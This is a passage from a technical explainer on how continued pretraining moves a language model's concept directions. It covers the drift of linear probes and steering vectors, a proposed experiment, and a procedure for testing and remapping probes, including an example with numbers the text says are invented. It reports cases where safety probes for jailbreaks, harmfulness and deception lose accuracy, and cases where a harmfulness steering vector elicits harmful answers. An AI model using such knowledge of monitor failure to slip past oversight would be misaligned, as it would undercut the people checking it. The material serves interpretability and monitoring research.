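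$$t_{\text{persistent}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

The results fit both formulas. The output curves for deleted rules lined up when the researchers rescaled time in proportion to $\eta$, and the representation curves lined up when they used $\eta^2$. At ten times the learning rate, the output changed about ten times sooner and the representations degraded about a hundred times sooner. Late in training, the distance from the original weights also grew roughly as $\sqrt t$, as expected from random movement.

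### Isolating the noise

Another possible cause of the slow damage is that ordinary training keeps making the deleted rules less likely even after the model has almost stopped using them. This continued pressure might eventually distort the representations.

To test that, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token whose score was already far below the top one. Training then stopped lowering the scores of the deleted rules, but the representations still degraded on the same schedule. This supports random variation between training batches as the cause, because the modified loss had removed most of the persistent pressure.

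Two other changes to the training altered the timing:

- **Weight decay**, which shrinks the weights toward zero, moved them away from their original values over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, where $\lambda$ is its strength. When this was shorter than the time the noise needed, the representations degraded sooner.
- **A pull toward the original weights** had the opposite effect. A weak pull delayed the damage, and a strong enough one prevented it for the whole run.

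Neither changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. In this grammar, the new behaviour needed only a small change in the weights, and most of the later change was unnecessary. A pull toward the base model's weights might therefore protect concept directions without slowing learning much. But a model must learn much more new content for mathematics or code than it does to drop half the rules of a known grammar, so a pull strong enough to protect a probe might also slow that learning.

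Re-warming also shortens the time weight decay takes to act. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula gives about 330,000 steps at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and 33,000 at $3\times10^{-4}$. The effect could be smaller in real models whose original pretraining used weight decay, because their weights have partly adjusted to it.

### From the grammar to real text

Luo and colleagues also trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then continued on English alone. Well before step 100 of the English-only training, the model had almost stopped writing French. They also compared its activations on normal French sentences with its activations on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to process French sentences.

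Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. Models taken from before step 1,000 recovered French almost immediately, while later ones took much longer. The same difference appeared with English and Turkish.

The second change still came very early by the standards of continued pretraining. With batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, 100 steps is about 3.3 million tokens. BioMistral's short run was more than a thousand times as long. But training a small model further without any French is an extreme case, and most recipes for domain models include some general text.

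The only test on a domain-adapted model used Qwen2.5-Coder, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues trained it on Python files rewritten to use one style of indentation or string formatting, and looked at the effect on the other styles. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". Both the bilingual and the Qwen tests used a single learning rate for the second stage, so the evidence for the $1/\eta^2$ rule comes entirely from the grammar test.

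Even there, the researchers fitted a new linear probe at every checkpoint instead of transferring an earlier one. They trained each probe on kept rules and tested it on deleted ones, so they could not detect a rotation shared by both kinds of rule. A probe frozen before the second stage might have failed earlier, and the learning rate might have affected its time to failure differently.

### How much more a re-warmed run could drift

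Suppose the $1/\eta^2$ rule did apply to concept directions in continued pretraining. For random updates, the squared distances add up, so the expected squared distance from the starting weights is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t^2$$

Take a run that decays from $\eta_{\max}$ to zero along half a cosine wave, ignoring the short warm-up. The average squared rate is

$$\eta_{\max}^2\cdot\text{average of }\left(\frac{1+\cos\phi}{2}\right)^2=\frac{3}{8}\,\eta_{\max}^2$$

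With $\eta_{\max}=3\times10^{-4}$, the re-warmed run's mean squared learning rate is $3.375\times10^{-8}$. A run at a constant $3\times10^{-5}$ has a squared rate of $9\times10^{-10}$ at every step. Over the same number of steps, the sum of squared rates is 37.5 times as large in the re-warmed run.

This is an extrapolation from very small models. The factor of 37.5 means that the constant run would need 37.5 times as many steps to drift the same distance, not that a direction would turn 37.5 times as far. After equal numbers of steps, the re-warmed run's weights would be $\sqrt{37.5}$, or about 6, times as far from their starting point as the constant run's. If all the updates had pushed in the same direction, the distance would depend on the sum of the rates and would be 5 times as great. It would therefore be hard to tell random drift from persistent movement from the endpoints alone.

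The squared rule may well not carry over, because it assumes that the average gradient neither damages nor protects the representation. Replay could produce a gradient that protects it, and training on code could produce one that changes it, since code introduces new patterns as well as leaving out old ones. When Luo and colleagues replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, the model went through a more complicated process of forgetting and relearning, which they left for future work. Batch size could also matter, because larger batches average out more noise, so persistent gradients could account for more of the movement. Code Llama's batches held 4 million tokens, compared with about 2,000 in the grammar experiments.

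The code runs in *Beyond Cosine Decay* show that the sum of squared learning rates doesn't predict forgetting alone. The re-warmed schedule has an average squared rate of about $3.6\times10^{-8}$. The run with a constant rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ has a higher value, $4\times10^{-8}$ before the final decay, yet it did better on the old web text. Starting from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not been decayed may also have helped, or loss may depend on the learning rate differently from how weight movement does.

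### Drift without re-warming

Borodin and colleagues never raised the learning rate above its final pretraining value in their OLMo 2 runs, but the singular vectors of the weight matrices still rotated, so a low rate doesn't keep the weights fixed. Luo and colleagues also used the final pretraining rate in the second stage of training their bilingual model, and its representation of French still degraded.

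The OLMo 2 runs also weaken the case that re-warming is necessary. The 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens reached its best math performance after about 20 billion more, and it was more accurate on school math problems than the released OLMo 2 model of the same size. A high learning rate may be unnecessary when a developer has a modest amount of good domain data, but without one a model might learn too slowly from hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary code.

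### The missing experiment

To measure how much drift re-warming causes, researchers need to vary only the learning rate. OLMo 2 1B would be a good base model because its pretraining data are public, so researchers can replay the same data it was trained on. Replaying substitute data can have a different effect. When Marek and colleagues trained a Llama chat model on hardware code, ordinary next-token replay with another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay.

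The new corpus could be the mathematics text that Borodin and colleagues used, at 20 billion tokens per run. Each row of the table would have three peak learning rates: the base model's final rate, about three times that rate, and about ten times it.

| Training text | What the runs would show |
|---|---|
| Mathematics only | The combined effect of the rate and the new domain |
| 75% mathematics, 25% original pretraining text | Whether replay protects concept directions or only the loss |
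| Original pretraining text only | The effect of the rate without a new domain |

All runs would start from the same checkpoint with the optimiser state reset, and use the same batch size, weight decay, context length and shape of learning-rate decay. With three random seeds per setting, there would be 27 runs. Each would take very roughly 100 hours on one Nvidia H100, so the whole set would need about 3,000 GPU-hours.

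A control run on general text is essential for separating the effect of the learning rate from that of the new domain. Suppose the truth direction rotated by 20° after training on mathematics and by 15° after training on general text at the same high learning rate. Much of the rotation would then occur without a new domain, and reducing the share of mathematics in the data might not prevent it. If general text produced only 3° of rotation, the mathematics would be the more likely cause.

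At each saved checkpoint, the researchers would run the same labelled texts for sentiment, truth and harmfulness. They would record how far each direction had rotated, and the AUC of the transferred probe and of a probe trained on that checkpoint. They would also need directions for arbitrary labels, because Tsatsos found that these can rotate about as far as a harmfulness direction. Steering tests take more compute, so they could be run on fewer checkpoints.

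Many of the checkpoints should come early in training. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies an image-and-text model, the median run completed 40% of its final weight change in the first sixth of training, when the learning rate was near its peak. Early checkpoints would also help identify the mechanism, because at a constant learning rate random movement should grow with the square root of the number of steps, while persistent movement should grow in proportion to the number of steps.

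Existing learning-rate sweeps could provide some evidence with little extra work. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained each model at two to nine peak rates, re-warming from zero every time, to teach it newer facts. Testing old probes on all of those models would show whether rotation increases with the rate, although the study concerns newer knowledge and not a specialised domain. Its scoring method would also suit probes, because it counts newly correct and newly incorrect items separately, and an unchanged average can hide many changes in both directions.

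### Equal tokens or equal domain performance

A run with a higher learning rate will usually have learned more mathematics after the same number of tokens. If its truth direction has also rotated further, the extra rotation could be a side effect of the extra learning. Comparing runs with equal math performance controls for this, and it is closer to the choice a developer faces between two ways of reaching the same skill.

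Marek and colleagues compared their small models this way and found that, at low rates, the number of steps needed to reach the target was inversely proportional to the rate. If the same holds here, a run at $3\times10^{-4}$ needs a tenth as many steps as one at $3\times10^{-5}$. The sums of their rates would then be equal, so persistent updates would move the weights equally far. The sum of squared rates would be ten times as large in the higher-rate run, so random updates would move its weights about three times as far. Matching on performance therefore separates the two explanations much better than matching on tokens.

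Comparing runs at equal math loss is difficult because the run with the lower learning rate may never reach the chosen loss. A checkpoint saved while the learning rate is high also has a higher loss than it would after a decay, so its loss understates what the model has learned. To correct for this, researchers could copy the model at several points in each run, train each copy briefly while decaying the learning rate, and compare copies from different runs that have the same math loss.

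The main comparison should still be at equal tokens, because it includes every run and doesn't depend on the choice of a performance target. The decayed copies would also allow a comparison at equal performance without repeating the full training. The general-text control has no new skill to match, so comparing it makes sense only at equal tokens.

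## How to test and realign a direction before reusing it

Nobody can yet predict from a training recipe whether a particular direction will survive continued pretraining, so a developer has to test it on the adapted model. The test requires activations from both the original and adapted models, and a few hundred labelled texts for each concept. If the direction has moved, the developer can repair it in several ways, some of which need no new labels.

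### The tests in order

1. Find out which model the adapted one started from. The obvious parent can be the wrong one. BioMistral descends from a chat model, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a sibling of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, since both descend from the Qwen2.5 base series.
2. Tokenise the test texts for both models and compare the token IDs. Use the same prompt template, token position, scaling and layer. Some software counts the embeddings as layer 0, and an error of one layer can look like drift.
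3. Run the base probe on the base model. The scores should match the original ones apart from rounding. If they don't, the extraction code has probably changed.
4. Run the same probe on the adapted model with its weights, offset and threshold unchanged. Record the AUC and the false-positive rate separately, because the threshold often fails while the ranking holds.
5. Train an own probe on the adapted model, using the same labelled texts and the same method. If it does badly too, try neighbouring layers, and choose among them on texts kept out of the final test.
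6. Add controls. A text-only classifier gives the AUC that word patterns alone can reach, and directions for arbitrary labels show how far any direction has rotated.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 on text from the new domain.
8. For a steering vector, first check that it works in the base model. Then try a range of strengths in the adapted model, with the old vector, a newly extracted one and a random one of the same length.

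Small tests can mislead. With 200 positive and 200 negative texts, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, which is larger than many of the losses reported for transferred probes. Testing both models on the same texts helps, because the difference between their AUCs then usually has a smaller margin of error than either AUC alone.

Domain text needs its own test because a probe can fail on new text even when the model hasn't changed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* studied deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using three datasets the probes weren't trained on. Restricting the activations to a few principal components brought the probes' performance close to that of probes trained on the new datasets, but the right components were hard to choose. Letting a language model choose them closed 78% of the gap on one dataset and 25%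 on another.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a general model further on code and wants to reuse a sentiment probe, trained on film reviews, to flag negative comments in code reviews. The company had set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 5% of positive film reviews. The numbers in this example are invented. Every classifier in the first table was trained on film reviews.

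| Test | Film reviews | Code-review comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier, AUC | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Base probe on base model, AUC | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Base probe on adapted model, AUC | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Own probe on adapted model, AUC | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| False positives on base model, old threshold | 5% | 9% |
| False positives on adapted model, old threshold | 17% | 24% |

On film reviews, the old probe still ranks examples well after the extra training, but its threshold no longer works. On comments, its AUC has fallen by 0.08, and a new probe recovers 0.07 of that. The adapted model still represents the sentiment of comments, but the old probe no longer lines up with that representation. When AUC is converted to class separation, the old probe achieves about 74% of the new probe's separation.

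The score fell from 0.95 on film reviews to 0.76 on comments, and more than half of that drop was already present in the base model's results on the comments.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking holds but threshold fails | All scores have shifted or stretched | Set a new offset and scale |
| Transferred probe fails but own probe works | The direction has rotated, or the concept is now clearest at another layer | Try nearby layers, then refit the probe or learn a map |
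| Both probes fail, though the base probe works on the base model | The concept is harder to decode linearly at this layer | Search other layers and collect more labels; otherwise use another kind of classifier |
| Both probes fail, and so does the base probe on the base model | The training texts don't suit these test texts | Train on labelled domain text |
| Probe works and only a new vector steers | The old vector has too little of the direction that later layers use | Use the new vector or map the old one |
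| Probe works but neither vector steers | Later layers don't respond to this direction, or the layer or strength is wrong | Try other layers and strengths, then prompting or fine-tuning |

These are only the likely causes. For example, a model's own probe can fail because it had too few labels, and the concept may still be there. The controls help with such cases. If the text-only classifier does as well as either probe, the test can't show whether that probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

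### Cheap repairs

For the code-review comments in the example, the repairs might give these results:

| Repair | AUC | Negative comments caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 0.76 | 26% |
| Refit on 50 labelled comments | 0.79 | 31% |
| Map learned from 10,000 unlabelled comments | 0.81 | 34% |
| Own probe trained on 2,000 labelled comments | 0.90 | 57% |

The AUCs are invented, and the last column follows from them if the scores of both classes form bell curves of equal width.

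The cheapest repair is a new offset and scale. The developer collects texts without the concept, here positive comments, and measures the mean and standard deviation of the old probe's scores on them in each model. If these are $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ in the base model and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ in the adapted one, each new score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\mu_0+(s-\mu_1)\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

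The old threshold then applies again, as long as the two score distributions have a similar shape. The developer can also set the threshold at the score that 5% of the positive comments exceed. With 1,000 comments, sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Neither method changes the ranking, so neither can help a probe whose AUC has fallen.

Refitting on a few labelled examples can change the ranking. But a new probe has thousands of weights, so one trained on 50 texts could fit them perfectly and still do badly on others. It is safer to start from the old weights and penalise movement away from them:

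$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_i \text{loss}_i(w,b)+\lambda\lVert w-w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

When $\lambda$ is large, the probe keeps its old weights and changes only its offset. A smaller value lets the labels turn it.

### Learning a map between two models

A map needs no labels, only the same texts run through both models. Let $h_i$ be the base model's activation for text $i$ and $h'_i$ the adapted model's. Regularised least squares finds a matrix $A$ and an offset $c$ that best predict one from the other:

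$$\min_{A,c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h'_i-(Ah_i+c)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert A\rVert_F^2$$

With $c$ the map is affine, and without it the map is linear. If the rows of $H$ and $H'$ hold the two sets of activations with their averages subtracted, the solution is

$$A^\top=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top H'$$

For a base model and its descendant, it may be better to penalise $\lVert A-I\rVert_F^2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that the map $A$ leaves a direction unchanged unless the texts provide evidence that it has moved.

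Steering vectors and probes transform differently under the map. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

$$v'=\big(A(h+v)+c\big)-\big(Ah+c\big)=Av$$

A probe has to give the same score as before, $w'\cdot h'+b'=w\cdot h+b$. If $A$ is invertible, then $h=A^{-1}(h'-c)$, and therefore

$$w'=(A^{-1})^\top w,\qquad b'=b-w'\cdot c$$

Suppose continued pretraining doubled the first of two coordinates and left the second unchanged. The steering vector $(1,1)$ becomes $(2,1)$, but the probe $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.5,1)$. The activation $(3,4)$, which scored 7 in the base model, becomes $(6,4)$, and the new probe still gives 7. Transforming the probe like a steering vector would give 16. The two rules agree only when $A$, the linear map from old activations to new ones, is a pure rotation or reflection.

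Inverting an estimated matrix magnifies its errors, so it is usually better to fit a second map in the opposite direction, $h\approx Bh'+d$. The probe then becomes $w'=B^\top w$, with offset $b'=b+w\cdot d$. Substituting the least-squares solution for $B$ gives

$$w'=(H'^\top H'+\lambda I)^{-1}H'^\top(Hw)$$

$Hw$ is the list of the old probe's scores on the texts, apart from a constant. Mapping a probe is therefore the same as training a new one on the adapted model to predict the old scores. A developer who needs only one probe can skip the full matrix, which would have nearly 13 million entries for a Qwen2.5 7B model.

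The equation also shows that this repair carries over the old probe's mistakes, because the new probe learns from the old probe's outputs. If the general model represents "biopsy negative for malignancy" as bad news, a map learned from biopsy reports will reproduce that error in the biomedical model's probe.

### Evidence from a code model

Most tests of such maps move directions between models of different sizes or families, not from a base model to a domain-adapted one. Lee and Kondor come closest to testing domain adaptation. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and moved them to several other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, using a map fitted on about 21,000 different unlabelled texts. The table gives the AUCs.

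| Concept | Source model | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | Untrained model | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.838 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 | Not reported |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
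| Moderation labels | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |

The sentiment and toxicity probes' scores barely dropped in the code model, even though its developers had trained it on 5.5 trillion extra tokens. Fitting a map doesn't produce such scores by itself, since the probes didn't reach them in an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. After continued pretraining on code, a linear map can evidently match the model's representation of these concepts to that of a general sibling.

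The jailbreak probe lost much more, and it did worse on the code model than on the general 14B model. These scores alone can't show whether the map was poor or the code model represents jailbreak attempts less clearly. They also don't show whether any of the probes would have worked without a map.

How well a probe transfers depends heavily on the text used to fit the map. When Lee and Kondor used only film reviews to move probes to Qwen2.5 3B, the sentiment probe scored 0.966, but the toxicity probe scored 0.596 and the jailbreak probe 0.523. With only chatbot prompts from a toxicity dataset, they scored 0.871, 0.902 and 0.941, respectively. Armstrong and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to move a sentiment probe with maps fitted on mathematics questions. A developer should therefore fit the map on text that contains the concept, preferably from both general sources and the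 new domain.

Layer choice also affects how well probes transfer, at least between models of different sizes. Averaged over the five concepts, probes from layer 14 of the 7B model scored 0.929 at layer 24 of the 14B model, while probes from layer 7 scored 0.633 at the last layer.

### Evidence from other pairs of models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used model stitching, which means learning a map that lets a computation start in one model and finish in another. They fitted maps in both directions between models of different sizes in the same family, training the two maps together and penalising round-trip errors so that each roughly undid the other. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and transferred to the 160-million-parameter model did about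 as well as a probe trained on the larger model.

Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they mapped steering vectors between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Some of the vectors make a model answer in another European language. For some languages, the mapped vector worked about as well as the recipient model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

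The same split appeared in their comparison of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2. Features for sentence structure mostly transferred well, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A map's success on one concept is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

Stitching also checks the map as a whole. Chen and colleagues put mapped activations into the recipient model and measured its next-token loss. When the activations came from the smaller Gemma model, the larger one's loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. Much of this increase probably reflects what the smaller model hasn't learned. A base model and its adapted version are the same size, but the same problem could appear on domain text because the base model has learned less about the domain.

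Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved steering vectors for eleven concepts between chat versions of Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. They count 4 failures in 216 cases, but their published results contain 108 comparisons, and the mapped vector did worse than no steering in 10 of them. In all 10, the recipient model's own vector also did worse than no steering, so the mapping probably did not cause these failures.

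However, that test was easy because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts from which they had extracted the vector. If there are fewer texts than coordinates, least squares can fit them exactly. The map then turns the old difference of means into the recipient's own, which is why the mapped vector works.

A harder test used maps fitted on texts for an unrelated concept. The mapped vector then did worse than no steering in 22 of the 108 comparisons. The harmfulness vector had produced harmful answers 88% to 98% of the time with maps fitted on the harmfulness texts, but did so 64% of the time or less in five of six cases with maps fitted on the unrelated texts. Vectors still needed some map to transfer between these unrelated models. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have residual streams of the same length, but vectors moved between them unchanged did worse than no steering in 10 of 14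 tests.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to adapted models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that an affine map should exist when two models share a tokeniser and training data. An adapted model usually keeps nearly all of the base model's tokeniser and starts from its weights, which is a large advantage over the pairs in most of these tests. But their training data differ by design, so a map might fit general prose well and code or clinical notes badly.

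### Rebuilding a direction from a few texts

Another approach describes a direction by its relation to certain texts. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used 300 shared prompts, called anchors. Let the rows of $Z$ be the anchors' activations in the old model, with their average subtracted and each scaled to length 1, and let $Z'$ be the same for the new model. A direction $v$ of length 1 becomes a list of its cosines with the anchors, and those cosines then weight the anchors' activations in the new model:

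$$u=Zv,\qquad v'=Z'^\top u$$

Kim and Han averaged these lists over several source models and rebuilt the direction in a held-out model. They tested ten concepts in five families of instruction-tuned models. Probes trained on the source models' anchor coordinates had an average AUC of 0.93 to 0.96 on held-out Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but 0.74 on Gemma. Performance was already strong with 75 anchors.

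They also steered Mistral with the rebuilt directions at strengths from −5 to 5. From the lowest strength to the highest, refusals rose by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. Random vectors had little effect. Steering for bias gave erratic results with both the rebuilt vectors and Mistral's own.

The method can rebuild the direction in the new model without labels. But Kim and Han chose which layer to use in each model by how well its directions agreed with those of other model families, and finding a model's own directions requires labelled prompts.

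Anchors are less suited than a least-squares map to transferring a direction from a base model to its descendant. If the model hadn't changed, the anchor formula would give $Z^\top Zv$, which is tilted toward the directions in which the anchors vary most. A least-squares map fitted on enough text with little regularisation would return $v$ itself.

Leask and Al Moubayed apply a similar idea to a single probe, writing its direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations without losing performance:

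$$w\approx\sum_{i=1}^{10} k_i\,h(x_i)$$

In the simplest version, a developer stores the ten texts and their weights $k_i$, runs the texts through the adapted model and sums the new activations using the same weights. If the activations have only rotated, the probe rotates with them. If they have also stretched, the developer needs to correct for the new model's covariance, because stretching affects steering vectors and probe weights differently.

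Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by affine changes. They also found that simple transformations sometimes partly explained why a base model's probe did badly on a fine-tuned model. The method is therefore attractive for an auditor who can store a few texts but not a large dataset. But ten texts give little protection against a change specific to one of them, such as a shift in the meaning of a technical word.

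### When to train a full own probe

For a single concept with plenty of labels, the simplest repair is to use the probe trained on the updated model during the test, or to train another on data that includes domain text. A map from the original model's activations to the updated model's saves more work when a developer has dozens of directions. They can test the map on a few labelled concepts and then use it to convert the other directions.

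It is still unclear whether the untested directions have moved correctly. Lee and Kondor propose restricting the map to directions used by a chosen set of probes, so that directions for other concepts tend to fail visibly. This can discard useful information. On Qwen2.5 3B, a privacy-violation probe outside the set had an AUC of 0.95 with a full map and 0.68 with the restricted one. A small labelled test of every important direction is more reliable than relying on either map.

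Labels are also hard to replace when the adapted model understands its field better than the base model did. Lee and Kondor found that mapped probes for toxicity and sentiment matched or beat new ones trained on 500 labels, and that adding 25 labels rarely helped, but the source model already represented those general concepts well. For the outcome of a biopsy or the correctness of a proof, the old probe's scores may be poor training data, and a new probe trained on expert labels could do much better.
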